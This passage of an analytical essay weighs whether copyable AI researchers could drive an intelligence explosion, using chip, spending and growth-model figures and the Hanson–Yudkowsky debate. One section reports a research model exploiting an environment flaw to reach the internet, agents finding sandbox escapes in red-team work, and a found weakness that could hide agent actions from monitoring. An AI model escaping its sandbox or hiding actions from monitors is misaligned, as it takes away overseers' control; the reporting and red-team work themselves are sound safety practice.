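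Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

They call the simulation simple, and it starts from fully automated software research, which no laboratory has achieved. Basil Halperin also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which estimated that today's loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration. The two findings are compatible because the estimate describes current AI, while the simulation assumes much more automation. The simulation matters most if software alone falls slightly short of the threshold, because a little automation elsewhere could then be enough to reach it.

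### Chips, spending and revenue in 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but its growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

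If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually fall to about the same rate. The 3.3-fold figure still reflects the surge of 2023, so it's probably too high as a forecast. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

Spending has also grown quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but most of it went on chips and data-centre sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

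If spending rose 1.84-fold in a year and new computing power rose 2.5-fold, each dollar bought about 1.36 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Larger budgets would then account for about two thirds of the growth, and better or cheaper chips for the rest. This estimate is rough because the four companies are not the whole market, and some of their money pays for buildings that will not hold chips until later. One supplier's sales show a similar split. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

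The revenue meant to pay for this spending has grown more slowly. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports 48% growth for Microsoft's Azure. These quarterly results are unaudited and include much ordinary computing. Revenue figures for the AI laboratories are also mostly unaudited and often come from press reports. But if spending grows 84% while cloud revenue grows roughly 40% to 50%, sales growth alone does not explain the growth in spending.

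A single laboratory can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both growth rates continued, a laboratory that started with a tenth of the world's chips would own all of them after eight years.

A chip's memory and its connections to other chips matter more for running copies than the number of operations it can perform. Epoch AI therefore built a measure of hardware performance that includes memory and connections. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by operations alone.

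The next table holds software fixed and starts from the earlier example, in which 100,000 chips run 900,000 copies.

| Growth rate used | Per year | After three years | Copies after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 14 million |
| World stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 36-fold | 32 million |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 64-fold | 58 million |
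| World capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 97-fold | 88 million |

The last row may be closest to what limits the number of copies, but it assumes that one year's growth rate continues for three years. Even the growth in the first row is far more than any employer could achieve by hiring. It is still small compared with the 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for chips and software together. That rate would give about 15,600 times as many copies after three years, mostly because of better software.

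Unlike better software, more chips can also run more experiments and train larger models, so the additional copies don't have to wait as long to test their ideas.

A laboratory's use of copies can grow much faster than its stock of chips for a while. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If the agents started with 1% of the company's computing power and the amount they needed doubled every month, they would use all of it in less than seven months. After that, the number of agents could grow only as fast as the supply of chips and the efficiency of software allowed.

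### What could slow the growth of computing power

Cunningham and colleagues say that electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy could limit computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Newer chips get more computation from each watt. Each year, OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold while the power capacity of its data centres tripled, a gain in efficiency of about a third.

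If the whole world matched that gain for three years, a stock of chips 16 times as large would need about 66 gigawatts, roughly 13 times the demand of New York City. A stock 36 times as large would need about 150 gigawatts, roughly 30 times the city's demand. AI researchers could design chips that use less power, and AI could prepare permit applications or find better sites. But power stations and transmission lines would still need builders, materials and the consent of local authorities, which more copies of a program can't provide.

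Memory is a further constraint because each copy needs room for its context. Memory chips now make up nearly two thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI. AI labour could ease this shortage fairly soon by developing software that stores each context in less space. It can do less to increase the supply of memory, because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. Most chips sold over the next two or three years will have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

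Data centres can be built faster than chip factories. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the most powerful data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Very large sites mainly help with training, because copies of an AI that work separately can run in many smaller sites. But construction can fall behind schedule. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

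Chip prices rise when all the laboratories try to grow at once. If buyers together offer twice as much money but factories can deliver only 50% more chips, the average price rises by a third. Each laboratory gets fewer chips than it planned for, and one that outbids the others leaves fewer for them. A forecast for one company can't simply be applied to the whole industry, because each laboratory's purchases make chips more expensive for the rest.

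Money could run short before electricity does. Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 after paying for operations and investment. A year later they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Meta also plans to issue $95 billion in securities to pay for AI infrastructure, with support from its chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Investors have begun to object. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%.

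Bank of America's estimates of spending in 2027 go up to $1.16 trillion, about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026. That would be a slower rise than the latest 84%. If each dollar again bought 1.36 times as much computing power as the year before, sales of computing power would grow about 2.2-fold. But SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, compared with total investment of $88 billion in 2026.

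The size of the economy would eventually limit this growth. If the four companies' spending kept rising by 84% a year, it would reach $4.5 trillion after three years, about 4% of current world output, and $28 trillion after six, nearly a quarter. AI could loosen this limit if it made the whole economy grow much faster, as in Davidson and colleagues' model. That would have to happen within a few years, before growth in chip spending had to slow.

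### Copies that people switch off

A copied workforce can also shrink overnight if the people who run it decide to stop it. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the way its environment was set up and reached parts of the internet, and the company responded by halting the training of its strongest models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both training and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. The pause had therefore stopped the normal internal use of OpenAI's best AI researchers as well as the training of their successors, even though the company still had the chips to run them.

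During the pause, OpenAI kept some agents working in teams that tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company announced on 23 October that it had fixed these flaws and resumed training without internet access. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

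All copies of a model share its tendencies, so a dangerous fault in one is a reason to stop them all, whereas a company that catches one engineer breaking the rules can suspend that engineer and let the others carry on. A pause also sets research back further as copies do more of the work. If copies double a laboratory's pace, switching them off loses half of the progress it would have made during the pause, and if they make it ten times as fast, the loss is nine tenths. Companies that compete closely may therefore become less willing to pause as their AI workforces grow.

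Governments can limit the number of copies too. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. American export rules forbid selling the most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies. But LaC News24 notes that the rules don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely, so a Chinese laboratory could still run copies on computers in another country.

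## Whether an AI laboratory differs in kind from an ordinary firm

Better software and more chips enlarge an AI workforce, but ordinary firms also improve their own tools and reinvest their earnings. Many have done so for generations, and none has left the rest of the economy behind. Hanson draws on this record when he calls AI self-improvement ordinary research and development. The strength of this evidence against the argument from copying depends on whether those firms had the same feedback loop as a laboratory that can copy its researchers.

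### Hanson's record of tools that improve tools

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. By his count in Hanson and Yudkowsky, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement have ever noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

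Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a team that would build computer tools, use them to build better ones, and so on. He then led such a team for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

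He later supported this with data on innovation in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he describes a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He also says that the few most-cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the pattern looks much the same in every field.

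When the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that one AI project might rapidly overtake the world, Hanson asked where its advantage would come from. He argued that everyone else is also trying to innovate, and that better software would help other programmers write better software nearly as much as it helped the project. Keeping its discoveries secret would stop rivals from building on them, but would also deprive the project of revenue. Hanson thought a broadly capable system would need thousands of good components, far more than a single project could invent. He likened people who expect otherwise to someone in the year 1000 who knows that industry is coming and imagines a single blacksmith inventing and making all of it.

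Hanson's book *The Age of Em* gives fifteen short arguments against a sudden local intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argues, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that society underfunds research, but not vastly. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of such an explosion, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests.

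In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discuss the point that firms are already "superintelligences" in a sense, because they can do far more than any individual, and that they improve only slowly.

Most of this evidence counts against a lone inventor with one brilliant idea. It weakens the argument from copying much less, and some of it supports that argument. If progress consists of thousands of small insights, a million competent copies are a good way to produce them, and Engelbart's small team had no such workforce. Copies can't so easily replace the users in Hanson's explanation. Thousands of different customers trying out a tool will find faults that its makers would never have found, and a laboratory that kept its best systems to itself would lose that information.

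One of the fifteen arguments is a direct objection to the software loop. Hanson holds that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, because good ideas are often impractical until computers are cheap enough to run them. If he is right, copied AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would soon exhaust the ideas that those chips can run. The estimates of r can't rule this out, since they all come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year.

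His forecasts about AI itself have fared worse. In the interview with AI Impacts, he thought AI able to replace people was probably at least a century away. Three years later, in *Foom Update*, he wrote that the latest AI systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and looked nothing like the start of an explosion. That was a reasonable description in 2022. By August 2026, Anthropic rated its own model as leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The rating is not evidence of an explosion, but skeptics can no longer argue against one by pointing to a lack of self-improvement.

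### Better tools and more researchers

The law of idea production has a separate place for each kind of feedback:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Better tools work through A, the level of technology, because engineers use today's technology to develop tomorrow's. More researchers work through R.

In Hanson's examples, the tools improve and the team stays about the same size. With R fixed, percentage growth rises only if β is below zero, that is, if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling, which is consistent with Hanson's observation that bursts of mutual improvement run out.

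If progress also enlarges the research workforce in proportion, growth accelerates whenever β is below λ, as in the software loop. Chips have a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. A fixed team of chip designers would therefore make smaller percentage gains each year, however good its tools became. Progress would accelerate if every doubling of chip performance also doubled the number of designers.

An improvement that makes each researcher more productive once has a different effect from one that creates more researchers, even if both double this year's output. Yudkowsky was trying to draw a similar distinction in 2008 when he added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs, to Hanson's list of reasons why one competitor might pull far ahead of the others. He thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied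 that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AI systems should build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do.

Three questions make the distinction more precise for any process that uses its own output as an input. Does its research increase the supply of researchers? Can that supply keep growing without reaching an external limit? Is the whole feedback loop strong enough to make growth accelerate?

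### Four older loops and the laboratory

A software firm with 100 researchers doubles its research labour if it earns enough from its latest product to hire 100 more. But it hires them away from other employers, so the economy as a whole gains few researchers. Over the years, higher pay will attract some students into the field, at the expense of other fields. The firm can accelerate for a while by hiring a larger share of the available researchers, as the leading AI laboratories have done since 2022, but eventually the supply of researchers limits its growth.

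A chip maker that designs new chips on computers containing its old ones has a tighter feedback loop, since its product is also its main tool. Semiconductor companies have worked this way for decades. Yet the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to maintain the same percentage growth, so better design computers did not fully make up for the rising difficulty of the work. Better chips let each designer do more, but companies still had to hire people to get more designers. If chips can run AI researchers, a company can also add to its research staff by making more chips.

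Machines can be used to make more machines, and nobody has to raise or educate them. But machines that only help people produce things don't add researchers, and they bring smaller and smaller gains when the number of workers is fixed. If a third of income goes to the owners of machines, as is roughly true in rich countries, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%. Machines that could replace workers entirely would remove this limit. Growth would then be much faster, as in Hanson's 1998 model, but it would keep speeding up only if the machines also improved technology.

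The human population before 1800 is the only earlier case in which new ideas increased the number of people producing ideas. Better farming fed more people, and some of them found further improvements. This loop was slow because a child takes many years to become a farmer or an inventor.

A laboratory with copyable AI researchers has the same kind of feedback loop. If its copies halve the computing power each one needs, the laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips without taking researchers from other employers. Buying more chips is closer to hiring, at least in the short run, because a chip that one laboratory buys is unavailable to others.

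| Case | Does research enlarge the supply of researchers? | Is the supply free of outside limits? | Is the loop strong enough to accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that hires out of profits | For the firm, but hardly for the economy | No, it depends on the number of qualified people | Only while the firm can take staff from others |
| Chip maker that uses its own chips | No, it improves the designers' tools | No, it depends on human designers | Not between 1971 and 2014 |
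| Economy that accumulates machines | Only if the machines do research | Machines can multiply, but human researchers can't | Not with a fixed number of workers |
| Human population before 1800 | Yes, through food | Partly: better farming offset the shortage of land, but children grow up slowly | Apparently, over thousands of years |
| Laboratory with copyable AI researchers | Yes, through cheaper copies | Partly: chips, experiments and physical limits remain | Unknown, since estimates of r lie on both sides of 1 |

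Premise 6 of the argument, that ordinary firms have no such loop, is true if it means that a firm's research doesn't create researchers. But something like the loop has existed in population growth, which is a precedent for copying.

The last row assumes that copies can do the whole job. An AI system that does half of a researcher's tasks is partly a tool and partly a colleague, and a laboratory that uses such systems has something in common with the chip maker. The comparison with population growth becomes better as AI can do more of the work without people.

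### How the population loop worked, and why it broke

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* models the historical loop. In the simplest version of the model, land is fixed, and the population grows until income per person falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. Each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, which everyone can then use, so a larger population improves technology faster.

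Suppose output is A · p^(2/3), where A is technology and p is the number of people. (The exponent is illustrative and corresponds to landowners receiving a third of income.) Output per person is then A / p^(1/3). If output per person always returns to the same level, p must be proportional to A³, so doubling technology eventually feeds eight times as many people. In this model, technology's growth rate is proportional to p, and population grows three times as fast as technology, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

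Kremer found that this fits estimates of world population surprisingly well for most of history. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the best technology. By 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The population of tiny Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, had died out. With so few regions, other differences such as climate and native crops could explain part of the ranking.

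With rising difficulty added to the model in the same way as for AI, population growth accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above one third. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips needs an r above 1 for its progress to accelerate. Its threshold is higher because additional people also grow food, which supports further people, while additional copies on a fixed stock of chips contribute only research. At an r of 0.5, a farming population's growth would speed up, but the laboratory's progress would slow down. Copies that earn money for more chips, or help to design them, make the laboratory more like the farming population.

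The population loop broke because births stopped rising with output, first in the richest countries. World population growth kept rising for decades because medicine and food supplies were improving in poorer countries, and it peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. People still had new ideas that raised income, but higher income no longer led to more people. In the law of idea production, R stopped depending on A, which is the case Jones analysed.

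*Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, shows how badly a forecast can fail when one link changes. They fitted an accelerating curve to past population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The title was partly a joke, but the curve did fit the past. World population growth has since slowed to about half its 1960s rate.

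A laboratory's managers, not the copies, decide how many copies to run, so a laboratory has no direct equivalent of falling birth rates. When software becomes more efficient, the managers can use the gain to serve more customers or run a larger model instead of adding research copies. Competition gives them a reason to keep adding copies, but safety concerns or a shortage of money could lead them to stop.

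### A new process or new numbers in an old equation

Yudkowsky thought that recursive self-improvement would be unlike anything since the origin of life. He argued in Hanson and Yudkowsky that evolution produced increasingly complex animals while evolution itself hardly changed, apart from rare events such as the appearance of sex, and that human science has produced better technology with the same human brain. An AI system that could rewrite its own design would have no such unchanging part, so he saw little value in extending past growth curves to it.

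Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on a new and untested theory, and said his own argument used an established understanding of innovation. He added that growth economists already study closely which changes raise growth rates, and asked how Yudkowsky's distinction compared with theirs. Shulman's version of the argument, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, is easier to compare with economists' work because its engineers stay at human level and computing hardware limits their number.

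An economist can write this into the standard model by making R depend on A. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do so, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Their models contain no special law for AI. On this reading, the standard model also describes an AI laboratory's growth, but with unfamiliar parameter values, some of which may lie beyond the point where growth accelerates.

Making the workforce depend on technology creates a feedback that no value of λ can give a fixed workforce, so it is a larger change than slightly altering λ or β. But Kremer had already modelled a workforce that depends on technology, with people instead of copies. An AI laboratory therefore differs in kind from a firm, but it differs from a premodern population mainly in speed and in what limits it.

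A familiar equation can still produce an extreme result. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports that the economist Anton Korinek sees a risk of a growth explosion within three years if AI research becomes fully automated. Korinek, of the University of Virginia, also leads research at Anthropic. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends treating AI as a "normal technology", but he makes an exception if something like recursive self-improvement brings a discontinuity. Even then, he argues, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

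Whether people class an AI laboratory with firms or with populations affects which history they start from. Those who class it with firms start from Hanson's count of three growth-changing bursts in all of history, and will want strong evidence before expecting a fourth. Those who class it with populations start from a feedback loop between population and technology that accelerated for thousands of years, and will mainly ask whether any step would hold back the AI version. Either starting point can mislead, because firms lacked the feedback in which research produces more researchers, and the population loop involved technologies and time spans that have little in common with software.

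The label matters much less once people measure the loop. It has no effect on r, on how far labour can replace experiments, or on how many chips a factory can make. It also does little to determine what society should do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chess estimate of r, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that either probability was high enough for society to need a plan.

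### Fast growth for one project or for everyone

Hanson has always argued mainly against the idea of a *local* explosion. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, a small team and its AI system start with a tiny share of the world's resources and, within days to months, become more effective than everyone else put together. Someone who rejects this scenario can still expect very fast growth.

Hanson accepted a version of the argument from copying and expected its benefits to spread. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his 2023 forecast that the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months, whereas it now doubles every fifteen years. If it doubled every four months, output would grow eightfold a year. Hanson has also suggested that earlier jumps in the growth rate came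 from better ways of sharing innovations, and that copying whole minds might be another such way.

Hanson gave reasons for this expectation in 2008. A competitor pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when past success makes further success easier, and when the law prevents firms from sharing. The gap narrows when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards, and when they buy from one another. The first living things on Earth seem to have eliminated all other life. Early farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

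Shulman expected less sharing, because a project that can run its own emulated engineers for less than it can charge for their work has little reason to hire outsiders or work with competitors. He also thought that a government that learned of such a project would take it over, and could then supply far more hardware than any rival had. Each software improvement applies to all of a project's hardware, so it is worth most to the project with the most hardware.

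The condition on r helps to decide between them. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later. With λ at 1 and the leader's first doubling taking six months, the leader's software is this many times as efficient as the rival's:

| r | At the start | After 24 months | After 40 months | After 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
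| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 17 |

A fixed lead in time matters less and less if progress slows, but becomes overwhelming if progress accelerates for long enough. Even at r = 1.2, the leader's advantage stays modest for most of the period. By month 50 the leader's software would be more than a million times as efficient as at the start, but physical limits or a shortage of experiments may well stop the acceleration before then.

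A lead in chips has a greater effect. Suppose the two laboratories start with equally good software, but the rival has half as many chips and learns nothing from the leader. At r = 1, the leader's software improves about 100-fold in 40 months and the rival's 10-fold. Even at r = 0.8 the gains are 26-fold and 7-fold. This supports Shulman's emphasis on hardware, whether or not progress accelerates.

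Imitation can cancel much of this advantage. A rival that can reproduce every improvement after three months never falls more than three months behind, however few chips it has. That delay leaves the leader's software 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's if efficiency doubles every six months, and eight times as efficient if it doubles every month. Faster progress therefore favours the leader unless imitation speeds up too. It might, since rivals can use copies of AI researchers to reconstruct the leader's work.

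Copying also changes how secrets get out. Researchers who move to another company take much of what they have learned with them, so hiring spreads ideas through an industry. Copies don't resign or found competing firms, so a laboratory in which they do most of the work could keep its methods secret more easily than one with thousands of human employees. But a thief who steals a model's parameters gets the whole workforce at once, which is impossible at an ordinary firm.

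Current evidence fits a race between a few leaders better than it fits one dominant leader. In *Foom Update*, Hanson noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three laboratories forming an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the money to build the next ones. It accepts that AI systems help to improve AI but doubts this leads to a fast takeoff. The two companies that have published the most about automating their own research reached similar stages at about the same time. Anthropic's rating of 26% was for August 2026, and OpenAI announced its "research intern" in September.

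None of these laboratories is tiny on a global scale, unlike the project in Hanson's scenario. By Epoch AI's estimate, the hardware OpenAI had for running models in 2025 equals about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026. A company of that size needs a smaller advantage than a garage project would to overtake everyone else. But it also has several competitors of similar size, and others own most of the world's chips.

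Comparisons of released models may understate the gap between laboratories. Anthropic's staff reported their largest productivity gains from a model that the company used only internally, and a laboratory that relied on copies for its research would have good reason not to release its best model. Outsiders could then compare the products but would learn little about the systems used to develop the next generation.

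Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, make a single leader less likely. Anyone with enough chips can run as many copies of an open model as a laboratory can run of its secret one. Better software has been making open models cheaper to run too, so they benefit from the same gains on which the software loop depends. If an open model could do a human researcher's whole job, no laboratory would have a monopoly on copied researchers, and the advantage would go to whoever had the most chips to run them on.
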